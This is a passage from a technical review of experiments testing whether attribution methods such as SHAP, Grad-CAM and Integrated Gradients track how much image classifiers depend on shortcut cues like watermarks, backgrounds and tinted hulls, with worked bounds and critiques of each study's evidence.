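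This limit bounds the error in using the gradient to predict the effect of changing the cue. If the gradient for the cue is $g$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then changing the cue by $t$ changes the output by $gt$, give or take at most $\beta t^2/2$. Suppose $g = 0.5$ and $t = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the effect lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so the gradient is a good measure of dependence. With $\beta = 2$, the effect lies between $-0.5$ and 1.5, so it could be positive or negative. How well the same score measures dependence therefore varies with $\beta$, which heatmaps don't show.

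Günther and colleagues study SHAP scores for decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The scores are informative if there is a fixed limit on the tree's depth (the number of questions in a row), and uninformative otherwise. The scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. If a tree is deep enough, its predictions at all other points can change while the scores stay the same.

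Additive models, where the output is a sum of separate functions $g_j$ of each feature, bring out how narrow a correct score can be. SHAP then gives feature $j$ exactly

$$g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)],$$

its contribution compared with the average. For the change from average to actual value, this measures dependence perfectly, however curved the functions are. Yet if the $g_j$ can be arbitrarily deep trees, Günther and colleagues count the scores as uninformative, because a correct contribution at one value of the feature reveals nothing about the next value. For a watermark that is either there or not, that hardly matters. For a cue that comes in degrees, such as brightness, it does.

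Günther and colleagues also consider redundancy, using two features that are always equal in the data. SHAP recombines feature values, so it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. For one class of models, they show that changing the model's outputs on those combinations can produce any permitted scores without changing any prediction on real data. In their positive results, an explanation counts as "informative" if it excludes some behaviour in even a tiny region, which is a much weaker requirement than ranking cues correctly. Their theorems are about tabular data, and they leave image classifiers to future work.

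### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define what they want to know and then evaluate the model repeatedly to find out. For $\min(1, a+b)$, four evaluations, one for each combination of cues present and absent, are enough to answer every question about removal, sufficiency and redundancy that the scores left unanswered. The number of combinations doubles with each further cue, so ten cues need 1,024 evaluations per image. Rare effects also take many evaluations to detect. If a cue changes the output in only one in a thousand of the situations that matter, a 95 percent chance of seeing the change at least once requires about 3,000 random trials.

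The answers can also be wrong because of how the inputs were edited. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan flips the prediction to "healthy", although the tumor is still fully visible. Taken at face value, the flip would suggest that the classifier depends on the irrelevant tissue. The errors lean consistently towards one class, so averaging over more trials would not remove them.

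Their correction leaves the classifier frozen and adds a small linear layer to its outputs, trained so that predictions on masked scans match those on the originals. LIME and SHAP then pick out features that better preserve the prediction on their own. But training the layer to undo the effects of masking in general is a drawback for measuring dependence, because some of those effects may come from the classifier's real dependence on the masked features. The measurements also describe the classifier with its new layer, which may depend on a cue more or less strongly than the original does.

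## Experiments that vary how well the cue predicts the label

Only experiments can settle how attribution scores behave on classifiers that people train in practice, because the theorems leave this open. Experimenters usually train a series of models on data in which a cue predicts the label to different degrees, then check whether the scores rise and fall to match. But a model can ignore a predictive cue, so they also have to establish how much each model uses it, which is most of the difficulty.

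### A dog in one to ten scenes

Yang and Kim (2019) built an early graded test, BAM, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They cut dogs and other objects out of one collection of photographs and pasted them at random positions into photographs of ten kinds of scene. For the graded test, they used only dogs and trained ten networks to name the scene. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet.

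The networks differed in how many scenes had dogs in their training pictures. Let $k$ be the fraction of scenes with a dog in every picture. At $k = 0.1$, only the bamboo forests have dogs, so a dog means the scene is a bamboo forest. At $k = 0.5$, a dog narrows the scene to five possibilities. At $k = 1$, every picture has a dog, so the dog carries no information about the scene. Yang and Kim expected the networks to depend less on the dog as $k$ rose. They tested this by comparing each network's accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

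| $k$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Drop (points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

To compute the scores, they rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, averaged it over the dog's pixels in correctly classified pictures, and subtracted the same average for the network with $k = 1$. They also tested TCAV, a method that scores a human-named concept instead of pixels. TCAV uses 100 pictures with dogs and 100 without to find a direction in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets. The dog's score for a class is the fraction of that class's pictures for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the network's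 output for the class.

The TCAV and Grad-CAM results closely followed the accuracy drop. The other methods' results changed much less from network to network. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, barely changed. The dog's outline stayed visible in its heatmaps at every $k$.

The drop is between 14 and 21 points up to $k = 0.6$ and close to zero from 0.7 on, which looks more like a single step than the general decrease with $k$ that Yang and Kim describe. They held out a tenth of their images for testing, or about 100 bamboo forests per network, so the lower accuracies have a standard error of about four points. The differences among the first six drops are no larger than chance would produce.

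The dog predicts bamboo forest only slightly less well at that point, since the chance that a picture with a dog shows a bamboo forest falls from one in six to one in seven. Perhaps one of the other scenes resembles bamboo forest. While that scene has no dogs, a network can easily mistake a bamboo forest without a dog for it, but once it has dogs too, the dog no longer helps to separate the two. The step could also be an accident of training, because there was only one network for each $k$ and one scene class under test.

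A high correlation with these drops therefore doesn't show that a score tracks how strongly a network depends on the cue. A score of 1 for the first six networks and 0 for the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with the drops. A score that fell in equal steps from $k = 0.1$ to $k = 1$ would reach only 0.87, and one proportional to the chance that a dog means bamboo forest would reach only 0.59. The result for TCAV and Grad-CAM is good evidence that they detect dependence, over ten networks instead of the two in the horse case. It can't establish that they track degrees of dependence, because the drops have only two distinguishable levels. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method whose scores hardly move can still correlate well if the small movements have the right pattern.

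A model's dependence on a cue may often stay flat as the cue becomes more predictive, then change quickly. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) contains no attribution scores, but it varies how often a shortcut accompanies the label in Morpho-MNIST, a set of modified handwritten digits. Methods for suppressing shortcuts brought no substantial gain over ordinary training until the shortcut accompanied the label in more than 85 percent of cases. At 95 percent, most of the methods improved the AUROC by roughly 5 to 10 percent. If dependence had grown in proportion to that frequency, the methods would probably have helped earlier. If it did not, an attribution score that rose smoothly with the frequency would match the correlation in the data more closely than it matched the models' dependence on the shortcut.

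BAM also tests for false alarms. Yang and Kim optimised a dog-like patch so that adding it left a network's outputs almost unchanged; in one example the outputs moved by 0.2, against an overall size of 31.9. Most methods still raised the scores in that region by more than 10 percent in over 80 percent of the pictures. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. But the plain gradient showed little contrast between a network trained to name the pasted objects and one trained to name the scenes, even though removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to chance and did not reduce the second's at all. A method can therefore avoid highlighting an irrelevant patch and still be poor at ordering models by how much they depend on a relevant one.

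### Labels that force a model to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained on BAM does not need to use the dog, because the scene alone predicts the label perfectly. Yang and Kim cite the drop in accuracy as evidence that some networks did use it. But no network had seen a bamboo forest without a dog in training, and accuracy might fall on such pictures just because they are unfamiliar. This second objection is weak against the graded series, because bamboo forests without dogs were also absent from training at $k = 0.7$ and above, where accuracy held up.

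Their label reassignment makes the argument unnecessary. It keeps each original label with probability $r$ and makes the cue match the new label. If $r = 0.7$, a model that ignores the cue could recognise every bird species without error, but the species would match the new label on only 70 percent of the pictures, and nothing in a picture except the cue indicates whether its label was flipped. Any expected accuracy above 0.7 must therefore come from the cue. With more than two classes, the limit is the highest probability that any original class is assigned any one new label.

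A model that ignores the cue can exceed the limit by luck on a finite test set. Zhou and colleagues tested on 200 pictures per pair of species. At $r = 0.9$, a model that ignores the cue and recognises the species perfectly would have about a 0.8 percent chance of scoring 95 percent or more. For lower values of $r$ the chance is negligible. At $r = 1$, a high score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the cue, because the original labels are intact and a model can score perfectly without it.

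The construction also implies a minimum flip rate, which Zhou and colleagues do not work out. Take any bird picture and make two versions, one with the watermark and one without. Both kinds of picture occur in the data for either species as long as $r$ is below 1, and their labels are opposite. A model that classifies both versions correctly must change its answer when the watermark changes, so a failure to flip requires an error on at least one of them. If the model's overall error rate is $e$, the worst case puts all the errors on the rarer combinations of species and watermark, which make up a fraction $1-r$ of the data. Hence

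$$\text{flip rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e}{1-r} \qquad (0.5 \le r < 1).$$

If a model has 95 percent accuracy at $r = 0.7$, changing the watermark must flip its prediction on at least 83 percent of pictures. This is a much stronger claim than saying the model uses the watermark. It also needs no assumption about how the network behaves on unusual inputs, because both versions of each picture are ordinary examples of the data.

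Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 new photographs for each of several bird species, most of them in pairs that classifiers easily confuse. They used five cues: blur around the edge of the picture, a darker centre, a vertical stripe of shifted colour, a vertical stripe of random pixels, and a watermark of "IMG" followed by four random digits. Each cue appeared only in the positive class. The watermark's position varied within a rectangle. They counted the whole rectangle as the cue's region in both classes, so high scores there were not errors, even in images without the watermark. The classifiers were ResNet-34 networks without pretraining.

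They began with $r = 0.5$, where only the cue predicts the label. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 percent accuracy, and for these the cue's attribution share should be close to 100 percent, whatever the cue's size. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent for regions covering 40 percent of the picture, so a pixel outside the region scored on average about 30 percent as much as a pixel inside it. Part of the shortfall may be noise, because the share adds up absolute values, so small errors over many irrelevant pixels can't cancel.

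The methods often gave the watermark region a higher share of the attribution when the watermark was present than when its absence was the evidence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for the watermark and predicts "negative" by default when it finds none. An engineer who looked only at negative predictions could easily miss that the watermark determines them.

### Accuracy and visibility

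A network learns a cue gradually, so Zhou and colleagues also computed the shares at intermediate stages of training. By the formula above, at $r = 0.5$ the flip rate must be at least 50 percent when accuracy reaches 75 percent and at least 90 percent when accuracy reaches 95 percent. A score that tracks dependence should therefore rise with accuracy.

SHAP scores for watermarks rose most consistently. For the other combinations of method and cue, the rise was slight or noisy. This is the paper's most informative graded comparison, because accuracy here is a reasonable measure of how well the model uses the cue, and each series keeps the network design fixed. The model has no other source of accuracy, so a noisy curve is a failure of the attribution score.

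In the next 100 runs, again at $r = 0.5$, Zhou and colleagues varied the cue's visibility over five levels and kept its region the same. For watermarks, the font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels on a picture 224 pixels wide. They wanted the share to stay flat, reasoning that a model that relies on a faint watermark relies on it no less than one that relies on a bold watermark.

Most combinations showed no consistent trend, but the share that SHAP gave to watermarks rose with the font size. This is a weakness in SHAP, which did best in the other tests. If the share rises both when a network learns to use a watermark and when the watermark gets bigger, comparing two models is reliable only if their watermarks look alike. The effect of size also makes the scores least helpful for faint artefacts, which people are most likely to overlook without them.

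### A lower bound on the cue's share

The remaining experiment varies $r$ itself. As $r$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the bird becomes a better guide to the label, and a model has less reason to rely on the cue. To say what share the cue should then have, Zhou and colleagues turn to the Shapley value, with accuracy as the quantity to divide. Let $M$ be the cue's region, $O$ the rest of the picture, and $a(\cdot)$ the model's expected accuracy when only the named part is available. The value for $M$ is its average gain in accuracy over the two possible orders:

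$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big].$$

With nothing available, accuracy is 0.5. With everything available, it is the model's ordinary accuracy $p$. The cue alone also gives $p$, because it determines the label completely, and the bird alone gives at most $r$. The two values always add up to $p - 0.5$. Dividing by this total gives the cue's normalised share:

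$$\bar v(M) \;\ge\; \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1},$$

which becomes $1.5 - r$ for a model with perfect accuracy.

When $r = 0.7$ and $p = 1$, adding the cue first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Adding it second raises accuracy from at most 0.7 to 1, a gain of at least 0.3. The average gain is at least 0.4 out of a total of 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 0.8. At $p = 0.95$, the bound is about 0.78.

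The bound sets only a minimum share, so a method that always put everything on the watermark would pass at every $r$. The requirement also loosens as $r$ rises, from a share of 1 at $r = 0.5$, where the model has no alternative to the cue, to any share above 0.5 at $r = 1$, where the model's dependence on the cue is most in doubt.

The Shapley share has another problem as a standard for dependence. Zhou and colleagues calculate $a(O)$ by comparing the model's prediction for one picture with the label of another that has the same bird and an independently drawn label, not by blacking out the cue. A perfect classifier's prediction follows the watermark, so it matches the other picture's label with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$. The exact share is therefore $0.5 + 2r(1-r)$, or 0.92 at $r = 0.7$.

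| $r$ | Shapley share, lower bound (perfect model) | Shapley share, exact (perfect model) | Flip rate (perfect model) | Flip rate, lower bound (95% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 100% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | anything | none |

For a perfect model, the Shapley share falls steadily while the flip rate stays at 100 percent until the end. At $r = 1$, even a model that ignores the watermark and recognises every bird gives the watermark a share of 0.5, because the watermark and the correct prediction always occur together and the cue alone therefore appears to give perfect accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the standard is truer to the data than to the model. Zhou and colleagues call this consequence of the definition somewhat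 counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

They trained 120 networks, one for each combination of six values of $r$, five cues and four pairs of species, and all exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For watermarks, the share from SHAP fell clearly as $r$ rose. The gradient also stayed within the permitted range, but only on pictures with the watermark. The other cues showed no such trend, even with SHAP. Whether the two species looked alike also made no clear difference, although the birds' appearance is more useful to a model when the species look different.

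Zhou and colleagues find it concerning that so many methods violate the Shapley range. Near $r = 0.5$ the criticism is fair, because every measure shows that the model depends almost wholly on the cue, so a share far below 1 is too low. At higher $r$ the criticism is less clearly fair. A flat curve could be correct for networks whose flip rates stayed high, and SHAP's falling curve could exaggerate a small decline. At $r = 0.9$, the accuracies allow flip rates anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. Nobody measured the flip rates on these networks, though this would only have required adding or removing a watermark. SHAP also divides the network's output among pixels, not its accuracy between two regions, so its share need not match the accuracy-based one.

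### Town and country behind traffic signs

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) used a more natural cue than a pasted dog or a printed watermark, the background behind a traffic sign. They rendered 82 German signs against urban and natural backgrounds. In the correlated datasets, each sign stood where the traffic code makes it most likely, so deer warnings appeared in the countryside and warnings about children appeared in town. In the uncorrelated datasets, the background was random. The cue therefore has only two levels of strength, each tested at three levels of variation in camera angle. Even in the correlated datasets, the background can only narrow the 82 signs down to those that suit the setting.

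They trained ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design, on each of the six datasets. They then used 16,400 pictures with correlated backgrounds to calculate what share of the total positive score lay on the sign. If the scores reflect dependence on the background, this share should be lower for networks trained on correlated backgrounds.

With Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that hides and reveals blocks of the picture, the share was lower in eight of nine comparisons, but only by 0.005 to 0.026. For the smaller ConvNeXt with frontal views, for example, it fell from 0.637 to 0.619. With Grad-CAM, the share was lower in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 0.128, but in one of the other two it rose by 0.041.

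Sielemann and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals and judge the trend significant. But the intervals describe variation between pictures, and the scores come from one training run per network and dataset. The intervals don't show how much a share would change if someone retrained the same network on the same data, which matters for a difference as small as 0.01.

Accuracy is a weak check on the scores because every network classified more than 99 percent of the signs correctly. The larger ConvNeXt, trained on correlated frontal views, scored 99.89 percent on correlated test pictures and 99.80 percent on uncorrelated ones. Its counterpart trained on uncorrelated views scored 99.88 and 99.83 percent. Correlated training therefore widened the gap between the two test sets by 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 of 49,200 pictures. Across all nine pairs, the gap widened by 0.04 to 0.10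 percentage points.

ResNet-50 showed the smallest shifts in Kernel SHAP, averaging 0.004 against 0.017 for the larger ConvNeXt. Sielemann and colleagues infer that it could find few useful clues in the background. Their accuracy figures don't support this, because correlated training widened the gap by the same average amount for both networks, 0.06 of a point. But accuracies were so close to the maximum that this doesn't prove the two depended equally on the background. A network that can recognize the sign well may also use the background without any effect on accuracy. Swapping the backgrounds behind the same signs and measuring the change in probability would have been a better test.

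Other factors changed the scores more than the correlation did. When the networks had to distinguish only signs of one shape, such as triangles, the Kernel SHAP share on the sign rose by 0.03 to 0.08. Sielemann and colleagues explain this by the sign's outline, which a network can detect only against the background and which is uninformative when all signs have the same shape. The type of network mattered even more. For the same frontal, uncorrelated training data, Grad-CAM put 55 percent of the positive score on the sign for the larger ConvNeXt, 82 percent for the smaller one and 92 percent for ResNet-50. Using these scores to rank the three networks by dependence on the background would therefore mostly reflect differences in architecture.

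### Comparing a model with two reference models

One response to such influences is to compare a model's scores with those of reference models instead of interpreting them alone. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, do this with a method called OSCAR. One of their test cases is a network trained to classify hair as blond or not in photographs of faces. Nearly all the blond people in its training data are women, so the shortcut is the person's gender, which can't be outlined in an image the way a watermark can.

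OSCAR needs two further networks. One learns the same task from data balanced by gender, and the other learns to recognise gender. For each network, Achara and colleagues divide every test picture into a grid, rank the cells by their mean Grad-CAM score, and take each cell's median rank over all the pictures. They then remove from the ranks of the test network ($T$) and the gender network ($S$) whatever the ranks of the balanced network predict, and correlate the remainders:

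$$\rho = \mathrm{Corr}(e_T, e_S).$$

A high value means that the test network differs from the balanced network in the direction of the gender network, focusing more on the parts of a face that reveal gender.

They varied the proportion of counterexamples, such as blond men, from 0.5 percent of the training data to 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. They ran similar tests for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. With the fewest counterexamples (0.5 percent of the training data for faces and X-rays, about 2 percent for brain scans), $\rho$ for ResNet-50 networks was 0.96 for faces, 0.91 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As counterexamples increased, $\rho$ fell and worst-group accuracy rose, as expected if both reflect dependence on the shortcut.

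Of the experiments that vary cue strength, this one gives the best evidence that heatmaps contain graded information about dependence. It covers three kinds of image, with five levels of cue strength and a separate measure of behaviour at each level. It also distinguishes between a network using a cue and merely representing it. A simple classifier could recover gender from the face networks' internal activations almost equally well at every level, with an AUROC of 0.98 at 0.5 percent counterexamples and 0.97 for balanced data, but $\rho$ and worst-group accuracy changed across levels.

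Still, $\rho$ has no fixed scale. It went from strongly positive to negative for faces but moved towards zero for X-rays, so a value of zero does not mean the same amount of dependence in both. Achara and colleagues suggest that this difference depends on whether the shortcut is concentrated in a few places or spread over the image. A correlation also ignores the size of the remainders, so a test network that departs only slightly from the balanced one can get the same $\rho$ as one that departs a great deal in the same pattern. The simplest comparison, which correlates the test and gender networks without using the balanced one, hardly changed for X-rays. The graded signal comes from the comparison with a network that has less reason to use the shortcut, so an auditor with one heatmap and no such network cannot get it.

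Achara and colleagues also used the maps to change the networks' internal features, weakening them at locations that OSCAR linked to gender and strengthening them at locations it linked to hair. They tuned the strength of the changes on other test pictures. Worst-group accuracy on faces rose from 21 to 75 percent for ResNet-50 and from 17 to 38 percent for InceptionV3, an older convolutional network. For ResNet-50, maps with the same values in shuffled positions left accuracy at 21 percent on average, so the locations mattered. On X-rays, ResNet-50 rose only from 26 to 30 percent, and InceptionV3 fell from 35 to 33. The maps located something that the face networks depended on, but the X-ray results give little support for the same conclusion about the X-ray networks.

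### Newer models

*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies cue strength more finely, testing concept scores on classifiers trained at shortcut rates from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

All four groups tested fairly modest networks that only classify images. Yang and Kim used ResNets, a design from 2015, as did Zhou and colleagues. The traffic-sign experiment used ConvNeXt networks, which date from 2022. Achara and colleagues also applied OSCAR to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They replaced Grad-CAM with a variant of LRP and found that OSCAR located shortcuts in a similar way. These results don't settle how the scores behave in large models that process images and text together, where a cue may compete with far more sources of information.

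## Experiments that show the same images to different models

A watermark can get a high attribution score just because it stands out in the picture. Varying how well it predicts the label in the training data does not rule this out, but showing the same pictures to several models does, because the watermark's brightness, size and position stay fixed. If $A(f,x)$ is the watermark's score when model $f$ classifies picture $x$, any difference between $A(f_1,x)$ and $A(f_2,x)$ must come from what the models have learned.

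To judge whether the difference is the right one, an experimenter also needs each model's dependence on the cue in that picture, for example the change in output

$$D(f,x) = f(x_{\text{with cue}}) - f(x_{\text{without cue}}).$$

Some researchers have measured this. Others have inferred it from the data on which they trained each model, and the inference can go wrong.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

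Clark and colleagues used this design for their watermark test. They made three versions of the data: a confounded one with the watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, a balanced one with it on half of each, and one with no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested them on all three versions. The table gives the mean AUROC, multiplied by 100. The 13-point drop in the first row is the effect of the shortcut.

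| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

For the attribution scores, Clark and colleagues prepared every test picture with and without the watermark, and divided the mean score on the watermark's pixels by the mean score over the whole picture. They used Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP with the settings from the horse case, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation to SHAP) and Deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back onto the pixels. The ratios below are for watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs.

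| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |

Without the watermark, the same region had a ratio of about 1 in every case. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark a ratio of 1.7. Across all three kinds of network, the watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2 to 3 percent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience and depend little on what the networks have learned.

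The figure of 2 to 3 percent understates the networks' influence, however, because it is a fraction of the variation over all the pictures, half of which have no watermark to score. Among watermarked pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the training data explain roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variation. All five methods also give the confounded networks higher average scores than the balanced ones, so the averages contain some information about the shortcut.

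That information would be hard to use. For Integrated Gradients, the ratio differs by 0.17 between the two kinds of network, while adding the watermark to a picture raises it by about 0.7. If the ratios roughly follow a bell curve, a watermarked picture from the confounded condition scores higher than a different watermarked picture from the balanced condition about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. These ratios are also averages over five networks, and a developer usually has only one.

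### Networks that had never seen a watermark

The networks trained without watermarks have the highest ratios, but the unfamiliar watermarks disturb their predictions too. Their AUROC falls by 2.7 points on the balanced test set and by 5.0 on the confounded one. Both sets have watermarks on half of their pictures, so if the watermarks shifted the output in random directions, AUROC should fall by about the same amount on each. The larger fall on the confounded set, where most of the watermarks are on dogs, suggests that the watermark tends to push the output towards "cat". If so, these networks do depend on the watermark, and a high score is not a false positive.

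A ratio above 1 might also be correct for the balanced networks, because they may use parts of the watermark as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues reasoned that if novelty explained the scores, only the networks trained without watermarks should have high ratios, and that if suppression did, those networks should have low ratios. Neither pattern appeared. But each kind of network could be responding to the watermark for a different reason, in which case even a perfect measure of dependence would be high in all three conditions. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and informativeness may both contribute.

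The accuracy table gives a rough ranking of how strongly the networks depend on the watermark. AUROC differs between the best and worst test sets by 13 points for the confounded networks, 5 for those that never saw a watermark, and less than 1 for the balanced ones. The attribution scores also rank the balanced networks last, but they place the networks that never saw a watermark above the confounded ones. AUROC can't prove that this order is wrong, because changes on individual pictures can cancel out. Clark and colleagues had both versions of every picture and could have recorded $D(f,x)$ for each network, but they compared the scores with the training condition instead.

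One of their comparisons is evidence against the scores even without this measurement. $D(f,x)$ has the same size whether one removes the watermark from the marked picture or adds it to the clean one. For a confounded network, the empty region is evidence for "cat" just as the watermark is evidence for "dog". But Integrated Gradients gives the region a ratio of 1.85 in the marked picture and 1.11 in the clean one, and at most one of these ratios can correctly measure how much the output depends on the watermark.

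### Reversing the colour code

Computers normally store black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed this code and retrained all the networks. The photographs look the same to a viewer under either code, and the networks behaved much as before. Those trained on confounded data scored 92.2 on confounded pictures and 78.2 on balanced ones, so they used the shortcut about as much as the networks trained on confounded data with the original code.

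But several attribution methods gave the opposite result. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now scored the region lower with the watermark than without it in all three conditions. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Only Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still scored the region higher with the watermark.

The baseline explains the reversal for Integrated Gradients. A pixel's score grows with the distance between its value and the baseline, which is zero here. A bright watermark has values far from zero under the usual encoding but close to zero under the reversed one, so its scores shrink no matter how much the network uses it.

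This comparison is better evidence against reading these scores as dependence than the small percentage of explained variation, because the networks rely on the same shortcut to a similar degree. It also shows that "salience" can refer to how visible the watermark is or to the numbers that encode its pixels. The watermark is equally visible under both codes, so visibility alone cannot explain why three methods reversed. Those methods respond to the numbers, whereas Deconvolution and LRP-αβ behave more like edge detectors.

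Clark and colleagues found a similar effect with lightness, a cue that has no location in the image. In the confounded version of their 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 96.8 on pictures altered the same way and 64.3 when lightness no longer predicted the class, a much larger loss than in the watermark test. The researchers then compared the attribution scores on the lightness channel with those on hue and saturation.

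Darkness and brightness were equally informative in the training data, so a score that reflected this should be high for both. Four of the five methods instead scored lightness higher in bright pictures and lower in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, scored lightness slightly higher in both darkened and brightened pictures than in normal ones, but only for the confounded networks. In the watermark test, however, it had separated the confounded networks from the balanced ones no better than the other methods did.

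All of these results come from one type of small network per task and five methods that work backwards from the output. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM or any method that removes parts of the picture.

### Measuring dependence by swapping parts of ships

Mohammad and Younis measured dependence directly. Their procedure, HullProbe, divides a photographed ship into six parts. A segmentation network first separates the hull from the superstructure above it. They tuned this network on ships whose deck line an annotator had marked. The software then finds the ship's long axis and divides each section into three equal lengths along it. To swap a part, the software rotates and scales another ship to match, fits the new part into the old one's outline, and fills any gaps. The ship's silhouette and the background don't change.

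Six parts allow only $2^6 = 64$ combinations of old and new, so HullProbe tests them all. Let $z$ list the parts that come from a donor ship $d$, and let $F_d(z)$ record whether the classifier still names the original ship's type. The influence of part $p$ is the probability that switching it, with the other parts held fixed, changes this result:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_p = \Pr_{d,z}\big[F_d(z) \neq F_d(z \oplus e_p)\big],$$

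where $z \oplus e_p$ is the same combination with part $p$ switched.

Mohammad and Younis subtract the influence measured in control swaps, which use donors of the ship's own type, from the influence measured with donors of other types. For the middle of the superstructure, the influence was 0.28 with other types and 0.18 with the same type, a difference of 0.11 when calculated from the unrounded values. The subtraction is valid only if both kinds of swap leave editing traces that affect the model equally. To check this, the researchers used donors of mismatched shape, which make worse composites, and the hull's share of the corrected influence rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

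Mohammad and Younis also planted a shortcut to see whether the swaps could measure it. They gave each ship one of two donor hulls, and each hull agreed with a two-way label in 90 percent of the training images. For each of three pairs of hulls, they trained three networks with each of five methods that suppress shortcuts to different degrees. Across the 45 networks, those whose predictions flipped more often after a swap to the other hull tended to have lower worst-group accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). Because the networks share hulls and training runs, Mohammad and Younis also resampled whole groups of runs, and the correlation stayed between −0.96 and −0.92.

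The flip rate and worst-group accuracy agree partly because they count some of the same errors. If a network classifies a ship correctly with one hull and wrongly with the other, the error raises the flip rate and tends to lower worst-group accuracy. A more independent check used a third hull that the networks had never seen. For one pair of planted hulls, swaps between the familiar hulls flipped 79 percent of predictions after ordinary training and 8 percent after the most effective correction. With the unfamiliar hull, the rate fell only from 23 to 12 percent. The first rate fell by about nine tenths and the second by about half, so even careful interventions don't give a single pattern of decline that an attribution score should match.

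### Five training methods and a tinted hull

To compare with attribution methods, Mohammad and Younis used a simpler cue than a swapped hull. They tinted each hull red or blue, with the colour correlated with the label, and measured how often changing the colour flipped the prediction. Besides ordinary training, they tried four ways of weakening the shortcut. Subsampling discards images until every combination of colour and label is equally common. JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains a second network with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. GroupDRO minimises the error on the group where the network does worst, and DFR retrains only the last layer, on balanced data. The last three columns of the table give the share of each attribution map that lies on the hull, which covers about 12 percent of the picture.

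| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Subsampling | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| JTT | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| GroupDRO | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| DFR | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both give the hull a larger share of the attribution than its share of the area. But neither method's attribution share changes by more than 0.05 as the flip rate falls by more than two thirds. Mohammad and Younis conclude that attribution can locate a shortcut but cannot measure how much a network relies on it.

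Grad-CAM does better at ranking the training methods. It puts eight of the ten pairs in the same order as the flip rate does. One exception is ordinary training and JTT, whose flip rates differ by less than the standard deviation among JTT's runs. The other, subsampling and GroupDRO, is more serious, because the flip rates are 0.34 and 0.20 while the Grad-CAM shares are 0.32 and 0.33. Mohammad and Younis don't report how much the shares vary between runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

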